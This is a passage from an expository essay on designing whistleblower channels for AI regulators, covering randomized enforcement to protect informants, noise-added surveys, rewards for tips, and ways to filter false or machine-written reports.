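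The wrongdoer sees only whether the official acts, not the informant's message. If the official always acts after a report and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the informant spoke. A threat of retaliation then works well and may frighten the informant into silence, so an official who follows reports too closely can end up receiving none. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the official should sometimes act without a report and sometimes fail to act on one.

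Consider a company where only one engineer saw a failed test, and managers think there is a 10 per cent chance that she has told the regulator. Officials demand the test records 90 per cent of the time if they have a tip and 10 per cent of the time if they don't. When a demand arrives, the chance that she reported rises to 50 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If officials made 30 per cent of such demands without any tip, the same demand would leave a 25 per cent probability that the engineer had reported. She would still be under more suspicion than before, but managers who punished her would be wrong three times out of four. A company that punishes an innocent engineer loses a useful employee, and in the model this loss makes threats harder to sustain.

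The extra demands cost the regulator money and annoy companies that have done nothing wrong, but they may also uncover violations that nobody reported. Leaving some good tips without a response is harder to justify. An official who believes that a model could help someone build a weapon can't reasonably wait just to stay unpredictable. For the most serious dangers, it would be better to make more routine demands than to ignore a tip.

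*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later test of a related idea in Bangladesh. The researchers worked with a large garment manufacturer and surveyed its workers by telephone about harassment by their managers. The survey recorded some workers' answers as given. For others, it recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said, so a manager who saw a complaint could not be sure that the worker had made it.

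Workers who had this protection reported much more. With direct questions, 1.5 per cent reported physical harassment and 1.8 per cent reported sexual harassment. With random noise added, both rates were nearly four times as high, after the researchers corrected for the false complaints the noise created. Reports of threatening behaviour, which just under 10 per cent of workers made when asked directly, rose by about 45 per cent. The researchers also tried having interviewers build rapport with workers, and leaving out the details that identified a worker's team. Neither significantly increased reporting.

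Researchers can correct for the noise because they know how much they added. Suppose a survey changes 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes", and 5 per cent of staff really have a complaint. It will record about 24 per cent as "yes", made up of the 5 per cent who complained and a fifth of the other 95 per cent. To recover the true rate, the researchers subtract 20 from 24 and divide by 0.8, which gives 5. Only about one recorded complaint in five is real, so a single "yes" is weak evidence against anybody.

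An AI regulator could use such a survey to ask a developer's staff whether a manager had ever told them to leave a safety result out of a report. In a company of 2,000 people, the noise would typically shift the estimate by no more than about two percentage points. In a team of 40, the shift could be 15 points, which would make the estimate useless. The method could therefore show how common a problem is across a company but not which test to investigate. It also works only if employees understand the noise and believe that nobody keeps the original answers.

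### Do rewards and anonymity encourage false reports?

Beri and Baker respond to the worry that rewards attract false tips by arguing that such tips weaken compliance only if they succeed. This argument comes from the economist Yehonatan Givati. Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is €300 million and a violator has a 40 per cent chance of paying it. If innocent companies are never fined, obeying the rule saves an average of €120 million. If false tips give innocent companies a 10 per cent chance of being fined, obeying saves an average of only €90 million, and more companies will find it profitable to cheat.

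This argument leaves out the work of reading reports. With 10,000 tips, the regulator might fine nobody wrongly and still use up its budget reading them, and the resulting delays would reduce the chance of catching a violator.

Existing programs offer mixed evidence on rewards. Stronger rewards under the False Claims Act brought more lawsuits without lowering the share that succeeded, but lawyers had usually screened those claims. At curl, where anyone could submit a report with almost nothing to lose, Stenberg blamed bad reports on people chasing rewards. According to LWN, he attributed the problem to humans rather than AI, which had only made the reports easy to submit. Rewards seem much safer where people lose something by submitting a bad report.

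Givati also found that the best reward rises with the company's expected gain from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower personally stands to lose by reporting. Beri and Baker think both are high in AI. A channel that kept sources truly anonymous would leave them with less to lose, so by the same reasoning it could pay less. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors and others who already have a strong incentive to find violations might not need the same reward.

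Anonymity makes lying less risky for the liar, but it also brings in honest people who would otherwise stay silent. Motives don't help much in telling honest sources from liars. At least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, whose reports had succeeded, seemed to have a grudge. A regulator that rejected every angry tip would lose some true ones.

### Ways to reduce false reports

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and people who lie on the SEC's form can be prosecuted for perjury. These penalties deter only people the authorities could find, so they do little to stop a stranger using Tor. They should apply only to deliberate lies. With a threshold of 4.9 per cent, a regulator wants to hear from an employee who thinks there is a one in five chance that her company hid a test. If she could be punished for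 being wrong, she would probably keep quiet.

Requiring a lawyer would stop most machine-written tips, because few lawyers would risk their reputation on thousands of invented claims. It would also stop some honest people. In the example with 11,000 tips, suppose the requirement removed all the machine-written tips, all but 100 of the other false ones, and half of the 50 true ones. The original first check would then pass 20 true tips and ten false ones. Two-thirds of the investigations would succeed, so an office that judged itself by its substantiation rate would choose the lawyer requirement. But the net value would be 1,910, compared with 3,370 for the better check, because the office would find half as many violations.

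Two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in one year, which seems to justify limiting repeat filers, but limits are hard to enforce if the office doesn't know who is filing. According to LWN, Stenberg tried banning people who submitted AI reports, but they could open a new account the next day. He also asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, but an anonymous channel couldn't use it.

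Software could group tips that make nearly the same claim, so that one official reads the group instead of each message. The office would still notice a new detail in the 400th version, and it wouldn't have to ban anybody. Proof of employment, such as a credential based on a work email address, would do more to limit a flood of tips from outsiders. Contractors and former employees might not be able to provide it, so tips without proof should go into a slower queue rather than be discarded.

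An advice service could prevent some mistaken reports. Beri and Baker recommend one to help potential whistleblowers work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. An engineer who had seen only a chart of a test's results could learn that the regulator would need the test's name and date, and might find while looking them up that her colleagues had repeated the test successfully. The advisers would need to be separate from the investigators and keep few records, because a note of her call could identify her even if she decided not to report.
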